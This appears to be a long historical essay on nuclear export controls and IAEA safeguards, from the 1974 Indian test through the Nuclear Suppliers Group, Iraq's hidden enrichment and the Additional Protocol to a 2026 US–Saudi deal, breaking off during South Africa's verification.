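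The test brought these problems to the attention of people who could act on them. Nixon and Kissinger had thought little of the NPT, and the White House, absorbed in the Watergate scandal, played down India's explosion in public. But on 3 June Kissinger endorsed consultations with other suppliers. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes the next steps. On 2 August Kissinger told his staff to go ahead with the consultations, starting with Moscow and Paris. He said he wanted other countries to share the work because he was reluctant to see the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". Later that month his advisers offered him a choice between a large, well-publicised conference and a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters, and he chose the smaller meeting.

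The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to discuss common limits on nuclear exports. In October 1974 it began circulating five proposals. Suppliers would sell only for peaceful uses, which excluded even nuclear explosions described as peaceful, and only under IAEA safeguards. They would take special care with exports involving enrichment, reprocessing or weapons-grade material. They would require buyers to guard what they bought, and might set stricter terms in unstable regions.

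### Why nothing could happen without France

If the other exporters imposed conditions, France could win their customers by selling without conditions. West Germany would attend talks only if all the key suppliers did, and American officials thought Japan was unlikely to join without France.

Competition to sell nuclear plants was increasing, and after the oil price shock of 1973 more countries wanted nuclear power. According to Sarkar's figures, France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5% in 1965–69 to 18% in 1975–79, and West Germany's rose from 7.5% to 20%. The United States weakened its own position in July 1974, when its Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium for foreign customers. European governments began to doubt they could rely on American fuel, which gave them another reason to develop enrichment and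 reprocessing themselves and sell the technology abroad.

Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, elected president of France the day after India's test, worried more about proliferation than his predecessors had. But his prime minister, Jacques Chirac, and the French atomic energy commission wanted to continue nuclear exports. Many followers of the former president Charles de Gaulle believed that more nuclear powers would weaken the superpowers' dominance and give France more freedom to act. French diplomats also did not want developing countries to see France joining a cartel.

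So France asked for assurances, and Kissinger gave them on 18 April 1975. He promised that the suppliers would decide everything by consensus, that their decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that their meetings would be informal and confidential. The seven governments met in London one week later.

These terms gave every member a veto. When a French official predicted that the result would be the "least common denominator", George Vest, the State Department official handling the talks, agreed that this was in the nature of such activities. The United States also offered France things it wanted in other areas. In May 1976 Kissinger advised President Gerald Ford to let an American company sell France an advanced computer for its nuclear weapons programme, partly in the hope that France would help tighten the rules on sensitive exports. The bargaining with France fits the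 explanation in *Eight Lost Years?* (Rabinowitz and Cameron, 2016), which attributes the limits of American policy in these years partly to declining relative American power and the continuing priority of containing the Soviet Union.

### Three sales that could not wait

While the diplomats talked, French and West German companies were arranging to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to three countries, two of which had secret weapons programmes.

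The largest deal was West Germany's with Brazil, signed in June 1975. It covered between two and eight reactors plus enrichment and reprocessing technology, the first export of the complete fuel cycle. News of the deal alarmed the State Department in the spring of 1975 and made it more anxious to bring France, and therefore West Germany, into talks. France was also negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. President Park Chung-hee of South Korea had secretly decided in December 1974 to build nuclear weapons (Cleary 2012, *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*). Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had told his scientists to build them after Pakistan lost its 1971 war with India, and India's test made the project more urgent.

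Because Kissinger had promised that the new rules would not apply to existing contracts, the United States had to take up each case separately. Its success depended mostly on how much it could threaten to withhold. South Korea relied on American troops for its defence, and it gave up the plant around the end of 1975 after American officials threatened to withdraw the troops and help for its civil nuclear programme.

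Pakistan had less to lose. In August 1976 Kissinger offered it 100 attack aircraft if it would give up reprocessing, and Bhutto refused. Giscard would not cancel the contract at first, but he did not object to Washington persuading Pakistan to cancel. If Pakistan cancelled, France would not have to compensate its companies or appear to have given in to American pressure. France eventually decided to cancel and, according to Stewart, informed Pakistan in March 1977.

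West Germany was too important an ally to threaten. Ford and Kissinger did not raise the Brazilian deal when they met Chancellor Helmut Schmidt in 1975. They did get safeguards that would also cover any other plant where Brazil used German know-how. The German enrichment process worked poorly, and Brazil later learned to enrich uranium in its own secret programme.

In 1976 France announced that it would export no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany made a similar announcement in June 1977. Both decisions went further than the rules the suppliers had just agreed on.

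### What the guidelines required

The suppliers finished those rules in November 1975 but kept them confidential. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978) contains the published text and the letters in which fifteen governments adopted it.

Before selling anything on the trigger list, an exporter had to obtain a formal promise "explicitly excluding uses which would result in any nuclear explosive device", which removed the excuse India had used. The exporter also had to make sure that IAEA safeguards would cover the item. The rules exempted research reactors built to run at close to zero power if they could make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. CIRUS could make about ninety times as much. The rules covered heavy water only once a country's imports contained more than 200 kg of deuterium in twelve months. Deuterium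 makes up about a fifth of heavy water by weight, so the limit was about 1,000 kg of heavy water, far less than a reactor like CIRUS needs.

The guidelines took a new approach to know-how. A buyer might import one enrichment plant under safeguards, learn how it worked and secretly build a second. A country that received technology for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production therefore had to accept safeguards on every plant of the same type that it started up over at least the next 20 years. Suppliers would presume, without requiring proof, that each such plant was a copy. The rule did not cover reactors, which a buyer could still copy without inspection.

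Buyers could not use an imported enrichment plant to produce uranium enriched above 20% without the seller's consent. They had to protect nuclear material against theft and needed the seller's permission to pass on the most sensitive items. If a buyer exploded a nuclear device or broke its safeguards agreement, the suppliers would consult one another and might stop supplying it. The suppliers promised only to "exercise restraint" in deciding whether to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. The United States had proposed requiring suppliers to help run any such plant they sold, but others objected strongly, and in the final text suppliers agreed only to encourage this.

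The guidelines were not legally binding. Each government applied them through its own laws, and in January 1978 Belgium, Japan and Switzerland said they did not yet have the laws to fully control technology transfers.

Vest reported to Kissinger that the guidelines had closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing weapons capabilities on its own. If the guidelines had been in force in the 1950s, India could have had CIRUS and its heavy water only by accepting inspectors and ruling out explosions of any kind. But by 1974 India needed much less foreign help. On the day of the test, the State Department's analysts noted that India was building two large reactors without safeguards, which could eventually make enough plutonium for 50 to 70 weapons.

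### The condition France would not accept

Exporters would have covered those reactors by requiring full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, at least in countries that still wanted to import. Under this rule, an exporter sells only to states that have safeguards on all their nuclear material, including material they produced themselves. Under the 1975 guidelines, a state outside the NPT had to accept inspection only of what it imported and what it made with those imports. It could run imported reactors for electricity and domestic ones for weapons, and importing fuel for the power reactors would leave more of its own uranium for the weapons reactors.

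Canada, which had learned from CIRUS, pressed for the stricter condition at the suppliers' meeting in September 1975. Before the meeting, British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour and two more that would agree if France did. France refused because the condition was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on countries that, like France itself, had chosen to stay out of the treaty. Britain suggested a "contamination" principle, under which any plant handling safeguarded material would also come under inspection. French officials said their own version would achieve practically the same result, but it would not have covered any plant that a state kept entirely separate from its imports.

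Kissinger would not risk losing France over the condition that buyers accept full-scope safeguards, so he did not support Canada. France agreed only to consider the condition in future. The Soviet Union supported Canada's position. In January 1978 it said it would keep working for full-scope safeguards, while Czechoslovakia and Poland announced that they would already require them. Yet when Canada stopped supplying India with reactor fuel and equipment to punish it for the test, the Soviet Union replaced Canada as supplier, with safeguards on what it sold.

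### Was it a cartel?

By October 1975 the press had reported on the secret meetings. Governments that wanted to buy nuclear technology, including those of Iran, Brazil and Yugoslavia, accused the suppliers of violating Article IV of the NPT. They argued that members of the treaty had given up the bomb in return for help with civil nuclear energy, and that the sellers were now adding conditions in private. Brazil made this complaint although it had not joined the treaty. In 1977 developing countries and people from the nuclear industry raised these grievances with American officials at a conference in Iran.

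Between 1976 and early 1978, the suppliers added eight members from Western and Soviet-bloc Europe. They had also discussed admitting customers from the developing world, possibly including India and Pakistan, but reached no decision. In September 1977 they agreed to publish the guidelines through the IAEA, mainly to dispel the idea that they were a "secret cartel". In their letters they said they recognised the need for nuclear power and wanted to remove safeguards "from the field of commercial competition".

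This was a fair answer to the charge that the suppliers were fixing the market for profit, since they did not agree on prices and went on competing for orders. It was a weaker answer to the complaint about Article IV because, at French insistence, the guidelines treated buyers inside and outside the NPT alike. Iran, which had accepted inspection of all its nuclear material, therefore faced the same "restraint" on enrichment and reprocessing as Pakistan, which had not. Requiring full-scope safeguards would have given countries a reason to join the treaty. Without that requirement, a country could stay outside, keep some plants uninspected and still buy on the same terms as a member.

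### The United States acts alone

In 1976, without waiting for the other exporters, the US Congress barred American economic and military aid to countries that bought or sold enrichment or reprocessing plants without full-scope safeguards. It strengthened the law in 1977. President Jimmy Carter's administration applied the law to Pakistan in 1979 because of the country's secret enrichment plant.

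The *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which Carter signed that March, required states without nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards to receive American nuclear exports. It also required the United States to end exports to any such state that exploded a nuclear device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India*.

Unlike the suppliers' guidelines, the Act sought to change existing agreements. Its renegotiation clause, now *42 USC 2153c*, ordered the president to immediately begin seeking current partners' acceptance of the terms required of new ones. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)* describes the several years of country-by-country negotiation that followed.

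India was the hardest case. The United States had built two power reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, and had agreed in 1963 to fuel them for 30 years. India refused full-scope safeguards and argued that a new American law could not change the existing contract. In 1980, after a grace period of about two years, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license further shipments. President Carter overruled it, and the Senate narrowly voted to let the shipments proceed. American supplies ended soon afterwards, and in 1982 France agreed to supply the fuel instead.

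The GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* that the Act had so far done little to create an effective international system, although it advised against major changes. The Tarapur case suggests that this was because India could turn to another supplier if a single exporter made its own rules much stricter. Even so, the Act committed the largest Western supplier to full-scope safeguards 14 years before the whole group adopted them.

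### Why the suppliers stopped meeting

Carter had reversed Kissinger's position when he took office in 1977 and asked the suppliers to adopt full-scope safeguards. Most supported him, but France and West Germany did not. France, again afraid of being isolated, said the group had achieved its aims and talked of withdrawing.

Carter cared even more about reprocessing, which he wanted to discourage at home and abroad. He preferred to address it in a wider forum that included buyers, and in October 1977 governments began a two-year study called the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of Carter's non-proliferation policy, told Stewart decades later that the study had in effect shelved the question of full-scope safeguards. The study did not settle the argument over reprocessing either, and in the end it showed that no technical fix would prevent proliferation.

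The suppliers held their last full meeting of the decade on 20 and 21 September 1977. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting. France argued that another meeting would only revive developing countries' suspicions, and several governments preferred to wait until after the NPT review conference of 1980. The full group did not meet again until March 1991. The guidelines remained in force throughout, but members had no regular meeting where they could compare suspicious buyers' orders or add items to the list.

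### Pakistan goes shopping

By then Pakistan had found another route to the bomb. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, gave Pakistan the company's centrifuge designs in 1974 and went home the next year to work on enrichment. (He later sold the technology to other countries.) Pakistan bought parts rather than trying to buy a complete plant, which the trigger list would have covered.

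One of these was the inverter, which changes the frequency of an electric current. Ordinary factories use inverters to control the speed of motors. A simple two-pole motor turns at most about once for each cycle of the current, so mains electricity at 50 cycles a second can drive it at no more than about 50 turns a second. A centrifuge has to spin roughly 1,000 times a second, so it needs a current of about 1,000 cycles a second. The trigger list included centrifuges but not the inverters that power them, because inverters are dual-use items. The suppliers had noticed this "grey area" during their meetings from 1975 to 1977 but never discussed it seriously.

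Britain discovered that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters and realized from this that it was building a centrifuge plant. Stewart says that the British knew as early as 1976, but the memorandum cited for this dates from March 1978, and the National Security Archive puts the discovery in 1978–79, so the later date seems safer. British officials spoke to the manufacturer, Emerson, and debated whether to require an export licence. The Department of Trade worried about the effect on ordinary business and doubted that a licence would work, but it dropped its objections in October 1978 because it saw no other practical way to stop the sale.

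Requiring a British export licence for inverters would achieve little if Pakistan could buy them elsewhere. There was no suppliers' meeting where Britain could raise the problem, so it approached governments individually. It started with the five whose companies it believed made suitable inverters (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland), then approached six more whose companies might make them. American diplomats were campaigning separately against Pakistan's programme, but they concentrated on reprocessing. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

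Stewart argues that the suppliers would probably have coordinated controls on dual-use items much sooner if they had kept meeting. This is plausible for the 1980s but less so for the first inverters. Britain had other reasons to avoid the group. It did not want to involve the Soviet Union, a founding member, in case Moscow used the issue to draw Pakistan closer. It also knew that France preferred informal contacts. Pakistan was already buying, and any change to the guidelines would have needed unanimous consent, which takes time.

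In 1981 Britain proposed that the Zangger Committee, which had more members and drew its authority from the NPT, control exports of centrifuge components. But the committee's job was to interpret the treaty's wording about equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, which doesn't cover ordinary inverters. The committee adopted only limited measures. Some governments added their own controls during the 1980s, but their lists differed, so a buyer refused by one country could still try another.

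## Iraq 1991: inspectors gain the means to look for undeclared work

Iraq tried to build a nuclear bomb as a member of the NPT, unlike India and Pakistan, which developed theirs outside the treaty. It had ratified the treaty in 1969, and from 1972 its agreement with the IAEA covered all its nuclear material. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year, counted the reactor fuel and found it all present. During the 1980s, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site.

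### The separators at Tuwaitha

Tuwaitha had dozens of buildings, and inspectors went only to the few where Iraq had declared nuclear material. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor there in 1981, Iraq put most of its effort into enrichment, which is easier to hide than a reactor.

Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The machine turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a large magnet. Lighter atoms follow a slightly tighter curve, because the radius depends on the square root of the mass:

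radius for uranium-235 ÷ radius for uranium-238 = √(235 ÷ 238) ≈ 0.9937

Iraq's larger separators bent the beam on a radius of about 1.2 metres. After half a turn, the two isotopes landed about 2 × 1,200 mm × 0.0063 = 15 mm apart, far enough for separate collectors to catch them. The method is slow and uses a great deal of electricity, and the United States gave it up soon after the Second World War. But much of the science was public, and the machines were mostly iron, vacuum chambers and power supplies, which exporters were not watching. Western intelligence agencies were looking for centrifuges and did not expect anyone to go back to a method from the 1940s.

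Iraq developed the separators at Tuwaitha and began installing them at a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. It was building a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat. By the time the Gulf War began in January 1991, it had made only small amounts of low-enriched uranium with the separators. It also had a centre for weapons design at Al Atheer and a centrifuge programme that relied on German engineers and imported parts.

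Iraq also misused declared plants. It secretly made a few uranium fuel elements, put them in the Soviet-supplied research reactor that inspectors visited, and separated several grams of plutonium from them. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from its declared reactor fuel. Inspectors found that fuel in place in November 1990. The IAEA estimated that a state with everything else ready could turn such fuel into bomb components in one to three months, so visits every six months might have come too late. Allied bombing of Tuwaitha stopped the work in January 1991, and the IAEA did not learn of the plan until 1995.

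### What the inspectors found

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council passed resolution 687, whose ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare everything it had that could contribute to nuclear weapons. The IAEA would inspect these items and remove or destroy them. Demetrius Perricos, a senior safeguards official, describes the preparations in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the American national laboratory PNNL. He recalls that IAEA officials went to New York during the drafting to make sure that their agency, and not another UN body, would do the nuclear inspections. The new UN commission for Iraq's other weapons had only three or four people and could offer little more than an aircraft. The IAEA formed a small Action Team, drew on its existing inspectors and entered Iraq in mid-May.

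Iraq had by then denied having any weapons-related nuclear material beyond what inspectors already knew of. Iraqi officials described Tarmiya as a factory for electrical transformers, but the first inspection team found a power supply that seemed too large for one and photographed big metal discs. Specialists who knew the wartime American programme recognised the discs as parts of separator magnets. An Iraqi defector had also described Iraq's programme to the Americans.

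In late June a second team followed American intelligence to a military base near Fallujah and saw lorries leaving with separator parts. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but the team still photographed the lorries. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium, but still denied wanting a bomb.

In September, the inspectors searched two buildings in Baghdad and found papers on the weapons programme that disproved that, including a progress report on the design of an implosion bomb. Iraqi officials took some of the papers back, then held the team in a car park for four days because it would not give up the rest. According to van Moyland's *The IAEA's Safeguards Programme '93+2'* (1996), Iraq might have produced a weapon in late 1993 if nobody had discovered the programme.

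The IAEA could not simply repeat these methods in other countries. PNNL describes the agency's access in Iraq as unrestricted, and Iraq had accepted that only because it had lost a war. Most of the important leads came from American intelligence and a defector. The agency's member states still had to decide how much access and information to give inspectors in peacetime, in countries that nobody suspected.

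### What the IAEA had not asked for

Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement by processing and enriching uranium without declaring it. The IAEA had also made little use of its powers under the agreement and had never asked for a special inspection in Iraq.

Pierre Goldschmidt, then the IAEA's head of safeguards, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1999) that the traditional system had "tacitly assumed" that states declared all their nuclear material. Lu (1998) notes in *The IAEA Strengthened International Safeguards Systems* that members did not expect the IAEA to search for secret plants except in extraordinary circumstances.

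A special inspection probably would not have succeeded anyway, since the agency had no particular building to name. Iraq could also have refused, and the Board of Governors would then have had to confront a government that many Board members supported in its war with Iran.

Some of the secret programme was also legal, at least in its early stages. Full safeguards did not apply to uranium until it was pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment, so inspectors did not monitor the plant at Al Qaim where Iraq extracted uranium from phosphate. The IAEA's timetable at the time normally required a state to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. Iraq had clearly missed this deadline at Tarmiya, which had already received uranium. But Ash Sharqat was unfinished and had received none, so Iraq could have built nearly all of it before having to tell the IAEA.

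### Reforms under existing powers

The Board could fix some of this without a new agreement. Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive* dates the IAEA staff's first proposals to October 1991, three months after Iraq's admission. The Board approved revised versions in February 1992.

In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections and acknowledged that it could use information from any source, including governments. The right was two decades old, but after Iraq the staff had reason to think that the Board would support them if they used it. A dispute with North Korea tested that support a year later.

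The Board also changed when states must describe new plants. Under the new rule (modified Code 3.1), a state has to provide design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction. If an enrichment plant takes five years to build, inspectors get about five years' notice before uranium arrives, up from about six months under the old rule. If inspectors or intelligence agencies find an unreported plant during construction, the state can no longer claim that its declaration was not yet due. Code 3.1 is part of the "subsidiary arrangements", the technical annexes to each safeguards agreement, so the IAEA had to get states to accept the change one by one. Iran later disputed whether it was still bound by the new rule.

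In February 1993 the Board endorsed a voluntary scheme under which states report their trade in nuclear material and certain equipment. The scheme was meant to let the IAEA compare exporters' reports with what buyers declared. According to the IAEA Bulletin, 52 states had taken part by late 1999.

The staff then started a larger project, Programme 93+2, named for its start in 1993 and its two-year deadline. The deadline fell in 1995, the year of the conference where NPT members would decide whether to extend the treaty. The programme's lawyers and technicians divided their proposals into measures the IAEA could take under existing agreements (Part 1) and measures that needed new legal authority (Part 2). In June 1995 the Board took note of the plan to carry out Part 1 and urged states to cooperate.

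The most important measure in Part 1 was environmental sampling. Work with uranium scatters tiny particles that are very hard to clean up completely, and inspectors can collect them by wiping a surface with a cloth. A grain of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. About 90 million of these are uranium-235 if the uranium is natural, and nearly 12 billion are if it is enriched to 90%. A laboratory can measure that difference in a single grain, so a few grains can show that someone has enriched uranium in a building or brought enriched uranium into it. A participant in the PNNL interviews recalls that a member state used the technique before the IAEA did. The agency used it in Iraq and later built its own clean laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna.

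Part 1 also included unannounced inspections and remote cameras, but inspectors could take samples only where they already had a right to be. During a routine inspection of Tuwaitha under the Part 1 rules, they could have wiped the walls for samples at strategic points in the reactor building, but they could not have gone to the building with the separators. They could have gone further inside a declared plant to check its design, but not into a building Iraq had not declared.

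### The objections to wider access

Part 2 of the programme included access to other buildings, and it met resistance. Van Moyland observes that governments gave the programme enormous support at first, but some hesitated when they saw what it might require of them. Germany and Japan objected most. Belgium, Spain and later South Korea also had reservations, according to reports at the time.

These countries had large civil nuclear industries and were not hiding weapons programmes. They complained about commercial secrets and unequal treatment, much as West Germany and Japan had in 1971. This time they worried mainly about inspectors' access to companies' research and to information about their trade in equipment. Germany, Japan and Canada were already among the most heavily inspected countries in the world because they handled so much nuclear material.

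Germany also argued that its constitution limited searches of private property, so the IAEA's staff dropped a proposal for access to buildings near nuclear plants. Van Moyland was not convinced, and pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention would soon allow challenge inspections anywhere, including at these buildings. Tax and customs inspectors could presumably enter them too.

Cost was also a concern, because the IAEA's budget had not grown since 1985 although it had more plants to inspect. Japan in particular wanted the reforms to save money. The agency's staff proposed making fewer routine visits to a state's declared plants if the state gave inspectors wider access and they found no sign of undeclared activities. The agency formalised this arrangement, called integrated safeguards, in 2002.

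In June 1996 the Board set up a committee, open to states that had safeguards agreements, to negotiate the text. Sixty-five states attended its first meeting that July. Mayhew thinks the committee succeeded partly because the delegates mostly argued about legal and technical details and kept other political disputes out of the talks. Some governments wanted to make the result compulsory, but others insisted that each state should choose whether to accept it. Mayhew thinks they insisted on this to get the text approved, not because they opposed it.

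The Board approved the Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997, nearly six years after Iraq admitted its programme. Each state had to agree to it separately, so a government hiding nuclear work could decline.

### One building under the protocol

A hypothetical case shows how the protocol works. A state runs a research reactor on a fenced site, and the protocol has just entered into force there. Within 180 days, the state must send the IAEA a much fuller declaration than before, which it then updates every year. The declaration must describe every building on the site, the state's uranium mines, any workshops that make equipment such as centrifuge parts, and fuel-cycle research, even where no nuclear material is present. The state must also give its plans for the next ten years and report exports of specialised equipment every quarter. In its declaration, this state lists building 14 as a store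 for spare parts.

Some months later, an analyst in Vienna sees in a satellite photograph that a new high-voltage line runs to building 14. Another government has reported that it exported equipment for handling uranium gas to the same site. A spare-parts store would not need the power line or the equipment. The IAEA asks the state to explain. It must normally do this before it requests access to settle a question, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

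If the answer does not settle the matter, the IAEA must normally give 24 hours' written notice of a visit, stating its reasons and what the inspectors plan to do. If inspectors are already on the site for a routine inspection or to check a plant's design, two hours' notice is enough, and in exceptional cases the IAEA may give less. Inspectors can then look around building 14, measure radiation, examine records and wipe surfaces for samples. Two hours may be enough to remove a few documents or small components, but hardly enough to dismantle an enrichment line and clean every particle off the walls.

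The state may protect its secrets through what the protocol calls managed access. It can cover a control panel, for example, or keep inspectors away from a machine with a commercially valuable design. But it must still let inspectors establish whether the building contains undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Inspectors have weaker rights away from the site. Lu explains that if a state cannot give access to a laboratory that does fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, or to a factory making nuclear equipment, it may try to satisfy the IAEA by other means. The IAEA may ask to take environmental samples at a place the state never mentioned, and the state may offer a neighbouring location if it cannot provide access. The Board must approve the procedures before the IAEA can sample across a whole region.

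Van Moyland warned in 1996 that if the IAEA had to give specific reasons, such as an inconsistency, before visiting places without nuclear material, states could dispute the reasons and each request would look like an accusation. The final text requires such reasons for some visits. The IAEA can visit any building on a declared nuclear site without first finding something wrong, but it needs an unresolved question about the state's declaration before it can visit a research laboratory or equipment factory elsewhere.

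The protocol would have made it much harder for Iraq to hide the separators at Tuwaitha, because inspectors would have had access to every building on the declared site. It is less certain that the protocol would have exposed Tarmiya. Iraq would have left that plant out of its declaration, and the IAEA would have needed a tip, a photograph or an export report to know where to ask for samples. The protocol improves the chances of finding such a plant mainly by giving the IAEA more information to compare, so a state hiding one has to keep more false stories consistent.

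### The exporters were already meeting

The Nuclear Suppliers Group also tightened its rules. In April 1992 its members agreed to require full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply and adopted a list of dual-use items. The group had met in The Hague from 5 to 7 March 1991, after a working group in February. Stewart attributes its return after 14 years primarily to the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, but the dates do not quite fit that explanation. Resolution 687 came four weeks after the meeting, the first inspectors arrived in May, and Iraq admitted its enrichment programme in July. British officials were already discussing the group's membership on 4 January, before the air war began.

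Iraq may still have influenced the meeting, because governments knew before the war that it was trying to buy suspicious equipment. In March 1990, for instance, British customs officers stopped a shipment of electrical capacitors that could have helped detonate a nuclear weapon. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the group's work on dual-use items, said the problem "was not suddenly discovered" because of Iraq, but he gave the war much of the credit for the support that led to an early agreement. The inspectors' findings therefore cannot explain why the suppliers met again, but they probably helped the talks progress afterwards.

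The working group met four times over nine months and reached consensus by February 1992. The dual-use list included precision machine tools, high-strength steel, high-speed cameras and inverters, the motor controls that Pakistan had bought in the 1970s. These items have many ordinary buyers, so the rules do not require safeguards on each one. Instead, the exporting government decides whether to license each sale. It asks what the buyer will do with the item and refuses if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a weapons programme or an uninspected nuclear plant.

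The members also agreed to meet at least once a year and to notify one another when they refused a licence, so that a refused buyer could not simply try the next country. The notices were slow at first, and members later introduced a computer system to share them.

The other decision in April 1992 made full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear material, a condition of supply. The condition addressed states outside the NPT, such as India and Pakistan, and Canada had first pressed the suppliers for it in 1975. It had little to do with Iraq and would not have blocked any sale there, because Iraq already had full-scope safeguards and was violating them.

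France's change of position was decisive. By March 1991 its officials had let others know that they were ready to accept the condition and were reconsidering whether to join the NPT, which France did in August 1992. Stewart connects this partly with Iraq and partly with the end of the Cold War. France wanted to launch disarmament initiatives, especially in the Middle East, and would have had little credibility outside the treaty. De Gaulle's policy of standing apart from both superpowers also made less sense when one was collapsing. With France on its way into the treaty, the whole group could adopt the condition without restricting trade among its members.

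Most suppliers already required full-scope safeguards. The United States had done so since 1978, and Germany had also adopted the condition on its own. A committee at the 1990 NPT review conference called for all suppliers to do the same, although the conference ended without a final document. The group's decision made these national policies more uniform, with exceptions for safety equipment and existing contracts. By 1994 other members worried that Russia was not complying, because it was supplying India with enriched uranium and a power plant. The suppliers still could not agree on anything stricter than "restraint" for enrichment and reprocessing technology.

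### How much Iraq changed

Iraq mattered more to the inspection reforms. The 1990 conference had also drafted recommendations on safeguards, and Mayhew thinks governments might have carried out some of them without a scandal. But within a year of the first visit to Iraq, the Board had reaffirmed the neglected power to make special inspections and changed the rules on design information. The most direct explanation for these changes is that Iraq had hidden its programme in places that inspectors did not visit.

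The discoveries in Iraq were only one of several influences on the Additional Protocol. The IAEA was still working on its proposals when it ran into trouble in North Korea, and its experience of checking South Africa's abandoned programme also shaped them. Without these other cases, the German and Japanese objections might have narrowed the protocol even more. The end of the Cold War also helped, since the United States and Russia were no longer competing for the loyalty of governments that disliked inspections.

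Even with this support, inspectors gained the new access slowly. The Board had approved 46 protocols by December 1999, but only eight had entered into force. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* lists Australia's as taking effect in December 1997 and Austria's on 30 April 2004. The protocols of the other countries then in the European Union took effect the same day as Austria's, almost 13 years after Iraq's admission.

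### Who still stays out

The IAEA counted 144 states with the protocol in force as of 30 June 2025. Guinea and Somalia joined them in 2026, bringing the total to at least 146. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports these two additions. It also says that the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force.

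The total includes some much weaker protocols. Those of the five nuclear-weapon states and India differ significantly from the model, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2021). At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Many of them have little or no nuclear industry, so their absence matters less than that of Brazil, Argentina, Egypt or Saudi Arabia.

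Brazil enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. It wants to protect its centrifuge designs, and it objects to accepting more duties while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. The NPT lets a state take submarine fuel out of safeguards, but Lu argues that the protocol requires states to declare nuclear activities whether or not they are peaceful, which helps to explain Brazil's caution about the submarine. Argentina and Brazil already inspect each other's plants through a joint agency, and Argentina has been reluctant to sign without Brazil. In 2011 the suppliers agreed to require the protocol from buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, but they also agreed to accept regional inspection arrangements like this one as an alternative.

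Egypt refuses to accept additional obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT. Algeria signed a protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024. Iran applied the protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in 2021.

Saudi Arabia has the most immediate decision to make. The nuclear cooperation agreement it signed with the United States in July 2026 does not require the protocol, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). Non-proliferation critics also object that the agreement does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does, so the country has a possible reason to keep the ability to develop them.

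A separate text on inspections, which the two governments sent to the IAEA for approval, sets the same notice periods as the protocol, 2 and 24 hours, but only for "covered" sites, where Saudi Arabia promises to keep any enrichment or reprocessing. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, called the terms "very satisfactory", though he said that a protocol would give more access. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report from November, notes that Grossi was then running for UN secretary-general and needed Washington to support him or at least not oppose him. The US Congress had not yet approved the cooperation agreement. Under the proposed terms, inspectors could visit every building at a covered Saudi site, which they could not do at Tuwaitha in the 1980s. To enter an undeclared plant elsewhere, like the one at Tarmiya, they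 would still have to ask for a special inspection.

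## North Korea and South Africa: checking whether a declaration is complete

The IAEA has demanded a special inspection against a government's wishes only once, in North Korea in 1993. At the time, it was checking the first declarations of North Korea and South Africa, which had both recently accepted full safeguards. A state under a new agreement lists all its nuclear material, and inspectors start their accounts from that list. Both countries had run plants for years without inspectors, and either could have made fissile material there and left it off the list.

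### Fifteen years of records

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and the list of nuclear material it submitted that October included a large stock of highly enriched uranium. African governments were especially concerned, and the IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to verify that the list was complete.

Inspectors mainly needed to know how much highly enriched uranium a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria had made between 1978 and 1989. All the uranium-235 that went into the plant had to come out in the enriched product, in the depleted uranium or as losses. But South Africa had more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium, and the material was worth so little that the operators had never measured it precisely. Stumpf (1995), of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, points out that the cylinders held far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched uranium did.

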